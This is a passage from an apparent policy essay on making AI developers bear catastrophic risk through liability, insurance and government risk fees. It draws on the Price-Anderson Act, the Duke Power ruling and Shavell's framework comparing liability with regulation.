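Other insurers have done less for safety. Trout acknowledges that some have set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that liability and insurance can do enough for AI safety. In a 2025 draft report, a California working group suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) published comments on the report objecting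 that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to pay for cover.

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy enough cover nor set aside enough of its own money could not deploy the model. Weil prefers this to letting developers choose private certifiers, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. An insurer outside the company could then block a deployment by refusing cover, but it would decide based on its own expected losses and would have no reason to count a patient's death that nobody could trace to the model.

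### The state as insurer of last resort

If private insurers can't cover the largest losses, a government could. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a risk-based fee for each large training run. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about that risk. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted. The fees could help pay for safety research.

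In the invented case, a fee of $2 billion a year that fell to zero once the developer took the precaution would fully correct its incentives. But the fee would have to be accurate, and developers would benefit if the survey underestimated the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

Compensation would still fall short, because the developer's $200 billion would leave $1.8 trillion unpaid after the attack. If the 340 million people of the invented country shared that bill equally, each would owe about $5,300, so the victims would largely be compensating themselves. Years of fees would cover only a small part of the bill. Trout also notes that no government could pay for a disaster that ended humanity.

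*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state support may let companies keep their profits while the public bears their losses. Some evidence for this comes from a US programme, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which the government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. They want developers and private insurers to pay the first losses, and the government to ask for concessions, such as security measures or greater openness, in return for covering the rest.

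### The Price-Anderson Act and Duke Power

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, and the reactor operators together pay about the next $13 billion. The operators' liability ends there. The last layer falls to the government, and Congress has promised to consider what more to do.

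The act has advantages for people who live near a reactor. After a serious accident, they don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and they know whom to claim from. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that an operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer with weak safeguards from escaping liability by blaming the attacker.

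The nuclear scheme's cap on liability is harder to defend. As Kierans and colleagues note, it limits what operators pay but not the harm an accident can do. The first two layers of coverage would pay for less than 1 percent of a $2 trillion loss. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off than they are now. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. But the nuclear scheme's fees did little to encourage care, because the government based them on a plant's maximum power and not on how safely the company ran it.

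Weil thinks the act is a poor model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so strict rules can make up for weak liability. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers.

An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two planned nuclear power stations in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, which was then $560 million. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978). The Court considered the cap a reasonable way to encourage private nuclear power. It also considered a guaranteed fund, along with Congress's promise to do more if necessary, a fair substitute for the residents' ordinary right to sue. It rejected the argument that the cap would make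 operators careless, reasoning that a federal agency had to license every reactor and that an accident would destroy the operator's own plant.

The decision doesn't support the idea that paying for harm entitles a company to risk it. The Court upheld a liability cap under which the companies might not pay in full, and it relied on Congress's choice and the licensing system. The residents had voted for members of Congress, and the agency could refuse a licence. An AI developer that wanted the same cap could not point to any comparable licensing law. The Court also asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, which is much easier to show than that the residents had good reason to accept the danger.

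### Liability compared with regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that bear on whether to control a risk by making people pay for harm afterwards or by setting rules beforehand.

| Factor | Favours liability if | Favours regulation if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risk better than officials do | Officials understand it at least as well |
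| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can identify and sue the company | The company is likely to escape suit |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases to settle | Checking safety in advance costs little |

The best argument for relying on liability to control AI is that developers understand their own models better than officials do, and the technology changes faster than most rules. Weil adds that regulators can require only precautions that already exist, whereas a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to invent new precautions. But governments know more about some dangers, such as how terrorists might build a weapon, and they can require companies to share their test results.

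When a model could cause a catastrophe or its weights are public, there are two reasons to favour regulation over liability: the developer may be unable to pay for the harm, and it may never be sued. The administrative argument for liability is that courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to examine safe companies too. This argument is weaker for frontier AI because there are few developers to inspect.

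The case for liability is stronger when the harm is more limited. If a developer's own agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may be able to identify the developer, which can probably afford the damages. A court can then examine what went wrong without a regulator having to predict it.

Regulation and liability also make each other more effective. A regulator could require developers to keep records that help victims trace an attack, and to carry enough insurance to pay them. Lawsuits can uncover dangers that a regulator missed. Safety standards, even voluntary ones, help a court decide what care was reasonable, though Kierans and colleagues point out that common practice is not always good enough. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo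 it could save.

Shavell thought that a company should not automatically escape liability because it had obeyed regulations. Otherwise, no company would do more than the rules required, even when it knew of a danger that the regulator had overlooked. This is a reason to doubt Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Under that proposal, a certified developer that later discovered its model could disable hospital systems would have less to lose by keeping quiet.
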